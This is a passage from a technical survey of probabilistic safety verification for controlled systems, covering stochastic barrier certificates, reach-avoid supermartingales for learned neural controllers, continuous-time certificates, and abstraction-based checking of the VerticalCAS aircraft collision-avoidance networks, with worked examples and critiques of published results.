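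The pendulum benchmark is a neural network trained to imitate a pendulum together with its neural controller. Both state variables have added noise with standard deviation 0.01. The unicycle is a wheeled robot whose four state variables are its two coordinates, heading and speed. Its conventional controller makes the closed loop switch between modes.

| System | Barrier | Cells | Certified safety | Time |
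|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Sum of squares, degree 2 | 120 | 0.93 | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Sum of squares, degree 2 | 480 | 0.94 | 118 s |
| Pendulum | Piecewise constant, linear program | 120 | 0.88 | 0.4 s |
| Pendulum | Piecewise constant, linear program | 480 | 0.97 | 209 s |
| Pendulum | Piecewise constant, gradient descent | 480 | 0.96 | 19 s |
| Unicycle | Sum of squares, degree 4 | 1,800 | 0.00 | 2,456 s |
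| Unicycle | Piecewise constant, linear program | 1,800 | 0.65 | 2,144 s |
| Unicycle | Piecewise constant, gradient descent | 1,800 | 0.64 | 20 s |

On the pendulum, the polynomial barrier does better on a coarse grid and the piecewise-constant barrier does better on a fine one. On the unicycle, the polynomial search runs for 41 minutes and returns the trivial bound of zero, while gradient descent certifies a bound of 0.64 in 20 seconds. That guarantee is still weak, because it covers only ten time steps of 0.01 seconds, or a tenth of a second of driving. The pendulum's bound of 0.97 applies to the network that imitates the pendulum and does not measure how well that network matches a real one.

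High dimension alone does not make sum-of-squares fail. For a linear quadrotor model with six state variables, the toolbox finds a degree-4 barrier in 3.4 seconds and certifies a safety probability that rounds to 1.00.

A linear test case gives another reason for caution about the comparison. It is the loop 0.5x + w in two dimensions, where both coordinates start within 0.05 of zero and must stay between −1 and 0.5. The true ten-step safety probability is above 0.9998. A piecewise-constant barrier with 64 cells certifies 0.99 in under half a second, whereas the sum-of-squares engine certifies 0.23 at degree 4 and needs 36 minutes to certify 0.90 at degree 30. Yet the quartic B = 16(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) meets all the conditions with η = 0.0002 and c = 0.01152, which certifies 0.88. Quartic polynomials can therefore do better than 0.23, and the low value comes from the toolbox's encoding of the problem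 or from its solver. The zero for the unicycle could have the same cause.

Solver accuracy also affects the computed bounds. In a thermostat example, the failure bound rises from about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ at degree 6 to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at degree 8. It should not rise, because the search at degree 8 includes every polynomial of degree 6, so numerical tolerance is the likely cause. Amorese and Lahijanian saw numerical instability in their own sum-of-squares runs once the multipliers reached degree 28, and they treat rigorous checking of the solver's output as outside their scope. Without such a check, a bound as small as 7 × 10⁻¹¹ may be less reliable than it appears.

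### Loops with deep network controllers

In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) verified four systems controlled by deep networks: a cart-pole, a pendulum and two standard test systems called Tora and B1. The noise enters through the sensors. The controller receives the true state plus a uniformly distributed error of at most r in each coordinate, and its action then drives the plant. Because this error is bounded, such a system may stay safe forever with positive probability.

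The tool UniQQ first searches for a neural barrier that proves safety for every possible error. If it finds none, it searches for barriers that bound the safety probability over unlimited time or, if that fails, over a finite horizon. It uses interval bound propagation to check the conditions on the values of the barrier B. For the growth condition, it tests a grid of states and requires a safety margin at each one. It computes the margin from the Lipschitz constants of the plant, the controller and the barrier, which limit how fast each can change between grid points.

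Without sensor error, UniQQ proved all four systems safe. For the cart-pole with r = 0.01, it found no ordinary barrier, although no simulated run failed. It did find a 2-inductive barrier, whose conditions cover two steps and so allow some single steps that an ordinary barrier forbids. At r = 0.03, the simulations contained 207 failures, and the tool computed safety probabilities instead.

In the probabilistic case, if a 2-inductive barrier B may grow by c in one step but not over two steps, the bound on the failure probability is 2B(x(0)) + c, compared with B(x(0)) for an ordinary barrier with no growth. The 2-inductive barriers took about 25% less time to compute but gave looser bounds. For the cart-pole, finding the lower bound on safety took 2,319 seconds with an ordinary barrier and 1,876 seconds with a 2-inductive one.

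Zhi and colleagues report each probability as an average of certified bounds over 10,000 random starting states. A few dangerous states can go unnoticed in such an average, as they can in a simulation from random starts.

Their theorem for an upper bound on the probability of staying safe over unlimited time cannot apply as printed. It requires B, outside the unsafe set, to be at most γ times its expected next value, with γ below 1. The largest values of B must then lie in the unsafe set, which contradicts the theorem's second requirement that B be lower there than at every starting state. Without this second requirement, the bound follows for any B between 0 and 1, so the requirement looks like a misprint.

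### Whether a barrier must exist

When a search fails, the system may be unsafe, the family of functions may be too small, or no barrier may exist. The last case occurs for the theorem with constant growth. Suppose the state starts at 0, increases by 1 at each step and is unsafe at 11, so the probability of failure within ten steps is zero. B must reach at least 1 at state 11 after eleven increases of at most c, so B(0) + 11c is at least 1. The best possible ten-step failure bound is therefore 10/11, about 0.91. A barrier that also depends on time avoids this gap, because the exact recursion is itself such a barrier.

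Reach-avoid over unlimited time has a better answer. In Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, the certificate is a bounded function v with a discount factor γ below 1. It satisfies these conditions:

- v(x) ≥ p for every starting state x, where p is the probability to be proved;
- v(x) ≤ γ E[v(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] in the safe set outside the target;
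- v(x) ≤ 1 in the target set, and v(x) ≤ 0 outside the safe set.

Such a function proves a reach-avoid probability of at least p. Earlier work had shown a converse for a single starting state, namely that a certificate exists if the true probability is strictly above p. The proof uses the expected value of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps to the target and failed runs count as zero. As γ approaches 1, this expected value approaches the true probability.

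In the four-cell corridor from the first section, the true probability from cell 1 is 0.762. With γ = 0.995, the discounted value is 0.753, which is enough to certify a threshold of 0.75. Thresholds closer to 0.762 require γ closer to 1, and this function cannot certify 0.762 itself for any γ below 1. This is why the converse requires the true probability to be strictly above the threshold.

With infinitely many starting states, the required γ could get arbitrarily close to 1, so that no single value works for all of them. Xue and Ong prove that this cannot happen if the next state depends continuously on the current one for each fixed disturbance, the safe and target sets are open, the starting set is compact (here, closed and bounded), and the true probability exceeds p at every starting state. A ReLU controller on a smooth plant satisfies the continuity assumption, but a controller that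 switches abruptly may not. The theorem does not guarantee that the certificate is a polynomial of manageable degree or a small network, so a failed search still proves nothing about the system.

For finite horizons, an earlier theorem for proving upper bounds on the probability of staying safe required the certificate to be bounded wherever the state might go next. With Gaussian noise the state can go anywhere, and every non-constant polynomial is unbounded over the whole space. A constant certificate gives only a useless bound of 1 or more. The 2025 conditions of Xue and colleagues drop this requirement, so semidefinite programming can search for polynomial certificates under Gaussian noise too.

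### The almost-sure claim that failed

Barrier functions can also help choose actions. A "zero" control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In a system without noise, the controller picks actions that keep the rate of change of h at or above −h, so h decays no faster than exponentially and never reaches zero.

Andrew Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2021) extended this rule to systems driven by continuous white noise by replacing the rate of change of h with its expected rate. It stated a theorem that a system obeying the rule stays safe with probability one. Clark later co-wrote *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which showed that both the theorem and its proof are wrong and gave a toy counterexample.

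Pure random motion illustrates the failure. Suppose the state x moves under white noise of unit strength with no control, the state is safe while x is positive, and h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h, so the rule is satisfied. Yet starting from x = 1, the state reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, within 100 units with probability 0.92, and eventually with certainty. This happens because the rule constrains only the average of h, and individual paths stray far from that average.

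The 2021 paper had used the same argument for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary, so Clark and Fan found a different proof that these functions guarantee safety with probability one. They then used these functions to derive a corrected condition for h. For example, suppose h = x and the state x moves with velocity u plus white noise of strength σ. When x is small, the controller must push away from the boundary with u of at least about σ²/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

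A real motor has limited force. If the controller's push is at most 1 and the noise has unit strength, a state that starts at distance 1 from the boundary eventually reaches it with probability at least e⁻², or about 0.135, even if the controller always pushes away from the boundary at full strength.

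## Learning a controller and its reach-avoid certificate together

The barrier searches described so far take the controller as given, and most prove only that the loop avoids danger, which a drone could do by never taking off. Žikelić and colleagues train the controller and its certificate together, and the certificate also proves that the loop reaches its target, with no limit on the number of steps.

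They tried the method on three tasks, each with two state variables. The simplest is a linear system with a limited action. The second is an inverted pendulum, whose state is its angle and angular speed. The controller has to bring both within 0.2 of zero from anywhere within 0.3. A state is unsafe if the pendulum has tilted by 0.6 or more and isn't moving back towards upright. In the third task, an agent starts near the left or right wall of a square room and has to reach a small square in the centre. Obstacles stand against the top and bottom walls, and the agent's actions lose their effect as it gets close to them. All disturbances follow a triangular distribution that peaks at zero and has fixed bounds.

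### The four conditions

The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). For a probability p below 1, it is a continuous function V of the state that satisfies four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- for some fixed ε > 0, E[V(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

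Proving p = 0.9, for example, requires V to be at least ten times as high on the unsafe set as on the starting set and to fall on average at every step. Multiplying V by 1 − p gives a stochastic barrier certificate that starts at 1 − p or less and reaches 1 on the unsafe set. The new element is ε; without a target and with ε = 0, the conditions reduce to the 2007 barrier of Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas.

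The four-cell corridor from the first section has a RASM simple enough to check by hand. It assigns 4 to the unsafe cell 0, 1 to cell 1, 0.225 to cell 2 and 0 to the target cell 3. From cell 1, the expected next value is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.98, a fall of 0.02. From cell 2, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, a fall of 0.025. All four conditions hold with ε = 0.02, so the probability of success from cell 1 is at least 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The true probability is 0.762. As with the discounted certificate for this corridor, other choices of V can prove any threshold below the true probability, but not the true probability itself.

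A threshold of p = 1 is impossible if there are any unsafe states, since 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

### Why the conditions prove success

As in the barrier proof, we freeze the loop as soon as it reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). V is then a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or less, so by the maximal inequality it reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, so the loop enters the unsafe set before the target with probability at most 1 − p.

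This argument alone would allow the loop to run forever without reaching either the target or the danger level. The strict decrease rules that out, because each step before the freeze lowers the expected value of V by at least ε, and V starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. The expected number of steps before the freeze is therefore at most 1/ε, which is finite, so the loop stops with probability one. With probability at least p, it stops in the target.

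With ε = 0, the proof of reaching fails. Suppose a controller keeps the system in cell 1 of the corridor forever. V then stays constant, so the weaker condition holds there, but the system never reaches the target.

The bound of 1/ε on the expected time is usually loose. It gives 50 steps for the corridor, where a run takes just over two steps on average.

### Training the two networks

The method alternates between a learner, which trains the controller and certificate networks, and a verifier, which tries to prove that the certificate is a RASM. Before the first round, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the controller alone, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The certificate's output passes through a function that is always positive, so the first condition holds automatically.

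The learner then minimises a sum of penalties:

- the largest excess of V over 1 among stored starting states;
- the largest shortfall of V below 1/(1 − p) among stored unsafe states;
- the average violation of the expected decrease, where the learner estimates the expected next value from 16 random disturbances;
- a penalty on large Lipschitz constants in either network.

The third penalty depends on the controller as well as the certificate. If V does not fall at some state, the learner can change the shape of V there or change the action so that the system moves towards lower values of V. A method that takes the controller as fixed can only change V.

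### Checking the certificate on a grid

Low penalties do not prove that the conditions hold, so the verifier covers the state space with a grid and uses interval bound propagation to bound V over each cell. These bounds are enough to check the conditions on the starting and unsafe sets, but the expected decrease is harder to check.

Let x be any state and y a grid point within distance τ of it, where distance means the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Write L_V, L_π and L_f for the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the controller and the plant. Going from y to x lowers V by at most L_V τ. It changes the action by at most L_π τ, so for the same disturbance the next state moves by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ. The expected next value therefore rises by at most L_V L_f (1 + L_π) τ. The expected decrease holds at x if the grid point satisfies a stricter condition:

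E[V(next state from y)] < V(y) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

A finite number of checks thus covers infinitely many states, but each check must hold with a margin of τK. Only a finer grid or smaller Lipschitz constants can reduce this margin.

To bound the expected value on the left, the verifier divides the range of the disturbance into cells, much as Mathiesen and colleagues do for neural barriers. It computes an upper bound on V over each cell, then sums these bounds weighted by the cells' probabilities. The result can overestimate the expected value considerably. For example, if a disturbance w has a triangular distribution between −1 and 1, the true average of w² is 0.167, but the upper bound is 0.232 with 12 equal cells and 0.197 with 24. With two disturbances, 12 cells per side make 144 cells, and the verifier has to bound V over all of them at each grid point.

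If a check fails, the verifier adds the failing points to the learner's stored states and refines the grid, and the learner resumes training. The process ends when every check passes. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

### What the method certified

Žikelić and colleagues compared their certificates with an earlier type that proves only that the loop reaches its target. For this baseline, they trained a certificate without regard to the unsafe set, rescaled it to be at most 1 on the starting set, and calculated p from its lowest value on the unsafe set. They limited each run of their own method to three hours.

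| Task | RASM | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 90.4% | Failed |

The comparison shows the benefit of including the unsafe set from the start. The baseline certificate for the pendulum decreases on average towards the target, but it was not trained to take high values on the unsafe set.

The true probabilities may be much higher than these bounds. In the linear task, every starting state lies within 0.05 of the target and more than 1 away from the unsafe set. A constant action of 0.15 in the right direction takes the system from any of these states into the target in one step, whatever the disturbance. So a controller that always succeeds exists, and the bound falls 6.7 percentage points short of 100% because the learned controller is imperfect or because the proof is loose.

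The theorem also assumes that the next state always lies in the modelled region, which the pendulum's equations do not ensure. The region covers speeds up to 0.7, but full torque can change the speed by about 8 in one step. As with the neural barriers of Mathiesen and colleagues, the proof does not cover runs that jump out of the region. A complete proof would have to either show that the learned controller never causes such a jump or count every exit as a failure.

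An optional last step raises the certified probability by rescaling V. It subtracts the lowest value of V, then divides so that the highest value on the starting set is 1. The printed formula then calculates the new probability from the lowest value on the unsafe set. This probability can be too high if V on the unsafe set is well above 1/(1 − p), because the verifier checked the expected decrease only up to that level. For example, if it checked up to V = 10 and V is 100 on the unsafe set, the system might go straight to the unsafe set once V exceeds 10. The proof then supports only 0.9, while the formula would give 0.99 or more. Using the highest checked level in the formula avoids the error.

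### Repairing a poor controller

A second experiment started from controllers that PPO had trained for only 20 rounds, instead of the 100 used in the first. With the controller fixed, the search for a certificate timed out on all three tasks. When the learner could also adjust the controller, it certified a reach-avoid probability of 96.7% for the linear system after four iterations and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance after three, but it still failed on the pendulum.

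Žikelić and colleagues conclude from the pendulum results that the method needs a decent initial controller. The failures with fixed controllers do not show that those controllers were unsafe. For the linear system, the 96.7% is higher than the 93.3% obtained from the better-trained controller, so differences of a few percentage points between these results may reflect chance in training.

### Why high probabilities are hard to certify

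A certified success probability of 93% still allows a 7% chance of failure. Raising the certified probability p makes the certificate V much steeper, because V must rise from at most 1 on the starting set to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. If the sets are a distance d apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/d, which is 999,999 for p = 0.999999 and d = 1. The margin τK grows in proportion to this constant, so the grid has to be finer to compensate.

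In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. The logarithm only needs to increase from 0 to log(1/(1 − p)).

| Threshold p | Least Lipschitz constant of a RASM, d = 1 | Least Lipschitz constant of its logarithm, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
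| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

If V now stands for the logarithm, the expected decrease becomes

log E[exp(V(x(k+1))) | x(k) = x] ≤ V(x) − ε

This condition is harder to satisfy than a decrease in the plain average of V, because the exponential gives high values more weight. If the next value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the plain average is 5, but the left-hand side is 9.3. The paper says at one point that this makes the condition easier to satisfy, which must be a slip. The exponential of a logarithmic RASM is an ordinary RASM, so the logarithm does not change what a certificate proves, but it helps with training and checking.

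The logarithm helps the check because a shift of τK in the logarithm multiplies the RASM by a fixed factor, which changes the RASM little where it is small. With a single Lipschitz constant for the RASM itself, the margin at every point has to be large enough for the RASM's steepest part. In an example from Badings and colleagues, p is 0.9999 and the logarithm is 5 at some grid point, so the RASM is e⁵, or about 148. With K = 20 for the logarithm and τ = 0.001, the logarithmic check requires the expected next value of the RASM to be below 145.5. The ordinary check requires it to be below −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. To reach the same limit of 145.5, the ordinary check would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each direction, which in two dimensions means thousands of times as many points.

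### Tighter Lipschitz constants

The verifier also needs an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, since computing the exact value is intractable. Žikelić and colleagues used the product of the norms of the layers, which is quick to calculate but often far too high. Badings and colleagues illustrate their improvement with this network:

ReLU(4a − b) + 2 ReLU(b − a)

A layer's norm here is its largest column sum of absolute weights. The first layer has column sums 4 + 1 = 5 and 1 + 1 = 2, so its norm is 5. The second layer has norm 2, so the bound is the product of the two norms, 10. It is calculated as if all of the first layer's output passed through the larger output weight, 2, although the first neuron has output weight 1.

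The new method tracks how strongly each neuron affects the output. In effect, it multiplies the matrices of absolute weights before taking a norm. Input a then contributes 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 and input b contributes 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, so the bound drops to 6.

The second step uses the fact that ReLU(x) is the average of x and |x|. With x in place of ReLU, the network is linear, so positive and negative weights can cancel, which leaves 2a + b, with norm 2. With |x| in place of ReLU, the bound of 6 still applies. Averaging 2 and 6 gives a bound of 4. This is the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the output changes by 4 per unit of a wherever only the first neuron is active.

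The calculation takes 0.2 seconds on the networks in the experiments. LipBaB, a solver that searches for the exact constant, took 0.5 seconds to return a first bound, which was 40% higher on average, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter bound than the quick method. A typical run calls the verifier three to ten times for about 20 seconds each, so the slower search would probably take more time than it saved.

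### Reaching 99.9999 per cent

Badings and colleagues tested both changes, separately and together, on the three original tasks and on a harder version of the linear task with unsafe blocks between the start and the target. They ran each setting ten times with a limit of 30 minutes, and counted a setting as successful if at least eight runs finished. The table gives the highest threshold that succeeded, up to 0.999999, with the average time in brackets.

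| Task | Neither change | Tighter Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.9999 (545 s) | 0.999999 (51 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder version | None | None | 0.99 (668 s) | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.9 (191 s) | 0.999999 (218 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.99 (391 s) | 0.999999 (227 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |

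The logarithm accounts for most of the gain, but the harder linear task needed both changes. For the original linear task at a probability of 0.999999, the bound on the certificate's Lipschitz constant averaged about 84. Because the starting and unsafe sets are 1.15 apart, the constant must in theory be at least 12 for a logarithmic certificate and about 870,000 for an ordinary one.

The verifier also saves time by refining the grid only where it might help. If a grid point itself violates a condition of the certificate, refinement can't fix the violation, so the verifier returns the point to the learner as a counterexample. If only the stricter condition with the margin fails, the verifier splits that cell.

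These runs also adjusted the controller, so each proof covers the final controller and may not hold for the initial one. The method is fairly insensitive to how the initial controller was trained. When Badings and colleagues supplied controllers from four other reinforcement-learning algorithms, most runs still reached 0.999999. However, no single group of training settings worked for every task. One group failed on several pendulum controllers. Another worked for all the pendulum controllers but failed on two other tasks when the initial controllers had been trained for a long time with two of the algorithms.

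Results become weaker with more state variables. For a linear triple integrator, which has three, the method certified a reach-avoid probability of 0.999999 in about eight minutes. For a planar robot, also with three, it certified 0.9999 in about seven minutes but failed at 0.999999. For a simplified drone moving in a plane, which has four state variables, the most in these experiments, it certified 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

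Grid size explains much of this limit. The drone's first grid used τ = 0.06, which needs about 1.3 million cells. The two-dimensional tasks started with τ = 0.01, which would need 1.6 billion cells for the drone. Steep certificates add to the difficulty. For the pendulum at 0.999999, K averages about 690. On a uniform grid with τ = 0.001, the logarithmic certificate would have to fall by about 0.7 at each step to cover the margin, and the grid would have about two million points even in two dimensions.

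### Certificates in continuous time

All of these certificates apply to the control loop only at its time steps, but a physical machine can enter an unsafe region and leave it between two steps. For motion driven purely by white noise, the probability of crossing a line at some point during a period is exactly twice the probability of being beyond it at the end.

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, learn certificates for systems that evolve continuously under white noise. Their method takes the controller as given. In one dimension, the closed loop has the form

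dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW

where f is the drift, which includes the effect of the controller, and g is the strength of the white noise dW. The expected rate of change of V takes the place of the expected change per step. For a function V that does not depend on time, it is

f(x) V′(x) + ½ g(x)² V″(x)

The second term comes from the noise, so a deterministic system doesn't have it. It raises the average of any V that curves upwards.

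If f(x) = −x, g(x) = 0.5x and V(x) = x², the expected rate of change of V is −2x² + 0.25x² = −1.75x², so V falls on average everywhere except at zero. Suppose the system starts with |x| at most 0.5, the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 2 and the target is |x| ≤ 0.3. V is at most 0.25 at the start and at least 4 on the unsafe set, so the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 0.25/4, or about 0.94.

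Neustroev and colleagues' certificate also covers staying in the target after arrival, which a RASM does not. In the example, V is 0.01 at |x| = 0.1 and 0.09 at the edge of the target. Once |x| has fallen to 0.1, the system therefore remains in the target forever with probability at least 1 − 0.01/0.09, or about 0.89. This is possible because the noise vanishes at zero, which they assume in general.

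As printed, their condition for staying is too weak to support this conclusion in general. It requires V to fall outside an inner core of the target but allows any behaviour inside the core. A system could keep drifting out of the core, with a new chance of leaving the target each time. If that chance were always 0.1, the system would eventually leave with probability 1. The bound holds if V also never grows on average inside the core, as in the example above.

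### Chaining certified tasks

A designer can split a long task into stages, each with its own controller and certificate. Suppose the first controller safely steers the system to a waypoint region with probability at least p₁, and the second safely steers it from any state in that region to the final target with probability at least p₂. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, the second guarantee holds however the system reached the waypoint, so switching controllers there succeeds with probability at least p₁p₂.

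The waypoint region has to match between stages in every state variable. If the second certificate assumes that a drone starts from a hover, a drone that arrives at full speed is outside that certificate's starting set, even at the right position. Each certificate's unsafe set also has to include every obstacle in the task, unless there is a proof that the system avoids the omitted obstacles during that stage.

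Ten stages certified at 92% each give a combined guarantee of only 43%, whereas ten stages at 99.9999% give 99.999%. Splitting a task can shrink the region each grid must cover, but every grid still includes all the state variables.

The bound for a stage can sometimes be tightened without a new certificate. The logarithmic condition implies that the expected value of the RASM, W, after each step is at most γ times its current value, for some γ below 1. W(x(k))/γᵏ is therefore also a supermartingale until the stage ends. If limits on the action and the disturbance mean that W takes at least M steps to reach 1/(1 − p), then W(x(k))/γᵏ must reach at least 1/((1 − p)γᴹ) before a failure, so the failure probability is at most (1 − p)γᴹ. With p = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and M = 10, the bound on failure drops from 1% to 0.35%, and the guarantee for ten such stages rises from about 90% to about 97%.

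## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked as a Markov decision process

Abstraction, the main alternative to a certificate function, divides the state space into cells and bounds the failure probability separately for each one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) takes as given neural networks that tell a pilot when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and uses an abstraction to check them.

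### Collision avoidance by table and by network

Large passenger aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which extrapolates both flight paths in straight lines and applies rules to choose an advisory. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it.

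Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the rules with the solution of a Markov decision process (MDP), a finite model with states, actions and transition probabilities. Dynamic programming produces a large table that scores every advisory in every state, weighing collision risk against the nuisance of an alert. Certified avionics have little memory for the table, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it.

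Because parts of ACAS X are not public, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, released VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on an early version of it. The VerticalCAS table has 36.4 million states and takes up 1.22 GB, compared with 103 KB for their networks. The networks, which covered only intruders in level flight, matched the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. Because they disagree with the table in some states, a safety analysis of the table does not automatically apply to them.

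### The random model of both aircraft

VerticalCAS describes an encounter between the pilot's own aircraft and an intruder with five variables:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft, from −8,000 to 8,000 ft;
- v₀, the own aircraft's vertical rate, from −100 to 100 ft/s;
- v₁, the intruder's vertical rate, over the same range;
- τ, the number of seconds until the horizontal separation falls below 500 ft, from 0 to 40;
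- the previous advisory.

A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. In the model, this means h is between −100 and 100 when τ reaches 0.

The state changes once a second. If the own aircraft accelerates vertically at a₀ and the intruder at a₁, then

h ← h + v₁ + a₁/2 − v₀ − a₀/2

while v₀ rises by a₀, v₁ rises by a₁ and τ falls by 1. Both accelerations are random. The intruder's is −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 ft/s². The own aircraft's depends on the previous advisory, which builds in a delay of one second.

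| Previous advisory | Possible accelerations of the own aircraft |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 (34%), −g/3 (33%), g/3 (33%) |
| Do not climb, or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3 (50%), −g/2 (30%), g/3 (20%) |
| Do not descend, or climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/3 (50%), g/2 (30%), −g/3 (20%) |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | −g/2.5 (50%), −g/2 (30%), g/3 (20%) |
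| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | g/2.5 (50%), g/2 (30%), −g/3 (20%) |

These five rows cover all nine advisories. After every alert, the own aircraft has a 20% chance of accelerating the wrong way in the next second. After an order to climb, its average acceleration is g/4 upwards, so an aircraft in level flight gains about 100 ft in five seconds.

The model draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the last, so the probability of five wrong-way seconds in a row is only 0.2^5 = 0.00032. But a pilot who misreads an advisory would probably keep going the wrong way, and if one pilot in five did so, the probability would be 0.2. The model therefore overestimates how often brief errors occur and underestimates how often they persist.

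There are nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each takes the other four variables as inputs, has five hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons, and outputs a score for each advisory. Each network has about 3,000 weights and biases.

### From the network to a finite model

The method first divides the input space into cells. For each cell c, the network verifier ReluVal finds a set A(c) that contains every advisory the network could give anywhere in the cell. ReluVal uses a sharper form of interval bound propagation that tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs.

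Value iteration, which applies the backward recursion repeatedly, then computes a bound P(c) on the collision probability from each cell. Cells that overlap the collision region have P(c) = 1. For the others,

P(c) = max_{a ∈ A(c)} Σ_i p_i · max_{c′ ∈ C_i} P(c′)

Here i indexes the nine combinations of the two aircraft's accelerations, and p_i is the probability of combination i. The set C_i contains every cell the aircraft could reach from some point of c under advisory a and combination i. The formula uses the worst advisory the network might give and, for each combination, the worst cell that might follow. Both choices can only raise the result, so P(c) is at least the true collision probability from every state in c.

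The table's designers solved an MDP to find the best advisory in each state, whereas Katz and colleagues solve one in which an imaginary opponent picks the worst advisory from A(c).

The last second of an encounter can be worked out by hand. Suppose the own aircraft is level, the intruder is 150 ft above it and descending at 45 ft/s, and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Any new advisory comes too late to affect the outcome. If neither aircraft accelerates, they pass 105 ft apart. If the own aircraft accelerates upwards, the gap shrinks by 5.4 ft, and the intruder's acceleration changes it by 2 ft either way or not at all. A near collision therefore requires that the own aircraft accelerates upwards and the intruder does not, which has probability 0.33 × 2/3 = 0.22.

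In a cell that contains all intruder altitudes from 148 to 154 ft, with the same vertical rates, the true probability is 0.33 at the bottom and 0 at the top. The method assigns at least 0.33 to the whole cell.

### Two sources of looseness

The bound is loose partly because the method approximates the network's policy over each cell. If the network advises a climb in most of a cell and a descent in one corner, the method allows either advisory at every point in the cell. The bound then reflects the worse of the two, even for states where the network never gives it.

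The rest comes from the transitions and builds up over time. Suppose the relative altitude changes by 55 ft every second, with no randomness. The altitudes that lead to a collision 40 seconds later then form a band 200 ft deep, the same depth as the collision region. With cells 100 ft deep, each cell's next position overlaps two cells, and the method uses the worse one. The band of apparent danger therefore grows by one cell per second and is 4,200 ft deep after 40 seconds. With cells 10 ft deep, it is 600 ft deep.

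Small cells everywhere would reduce both errors, but there would be too many of them, so Katz and colleagues split cells only where it helps. To reduce the policy error, they start with one cell that covers the entire input space and split any cell in which the verifier finds more than one possible advisory, until it reaches a minimum size. This leaves large cells where the network always gives the same advisory and small ones along the boundaries between advisories.

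The program avoids many calls to the verifier by first running the network at the corners of each cell. If the corners give different advisories, the cell contains more than one, so the program splits it without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions in which neighbouring corners differ. If all corners give the same advisory, a different one may still occur inside the cell, so the program calls the verifier. For the full model, this method took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds when every split cut all dimensions and an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid.

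Reducing the transition error requires splitting cells during value iteration, once estimates of P are available. For each combination of accelerations, the program compares the highest and lowest values of P among the possible next cells, and it splits the current cell if the gap exceeds a threshold. For example, values of 0.13 and 0.03 give a gap of 0.10, which would trigger a split at a threshold of 0.05. A similar test splits a cell when its possible advisories lead to very different collision probabilities, which further reduces the policy error.

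### How the bound fell from 1.0 to 0.0268

Katz and colleagues first tested these techniques on a smaller problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s. They chose a high rate because early experiments had shown the most looseness at high rates. Besides τ and the previous advisory, the only variables left are the relative altitude and the own aircraft's vertical rate, so they call this version two-dimensional. The table gives the highest collision bound over all cells with 40 seconds left.

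| Splitting during value iteration | Cells | Time on five cores | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁵ | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Transition gap above 0.5 | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Transition gap above 0.1 | 2.3 × 10⁶ | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Transition gap above 0.005 | 8.9 × 10⁶ | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
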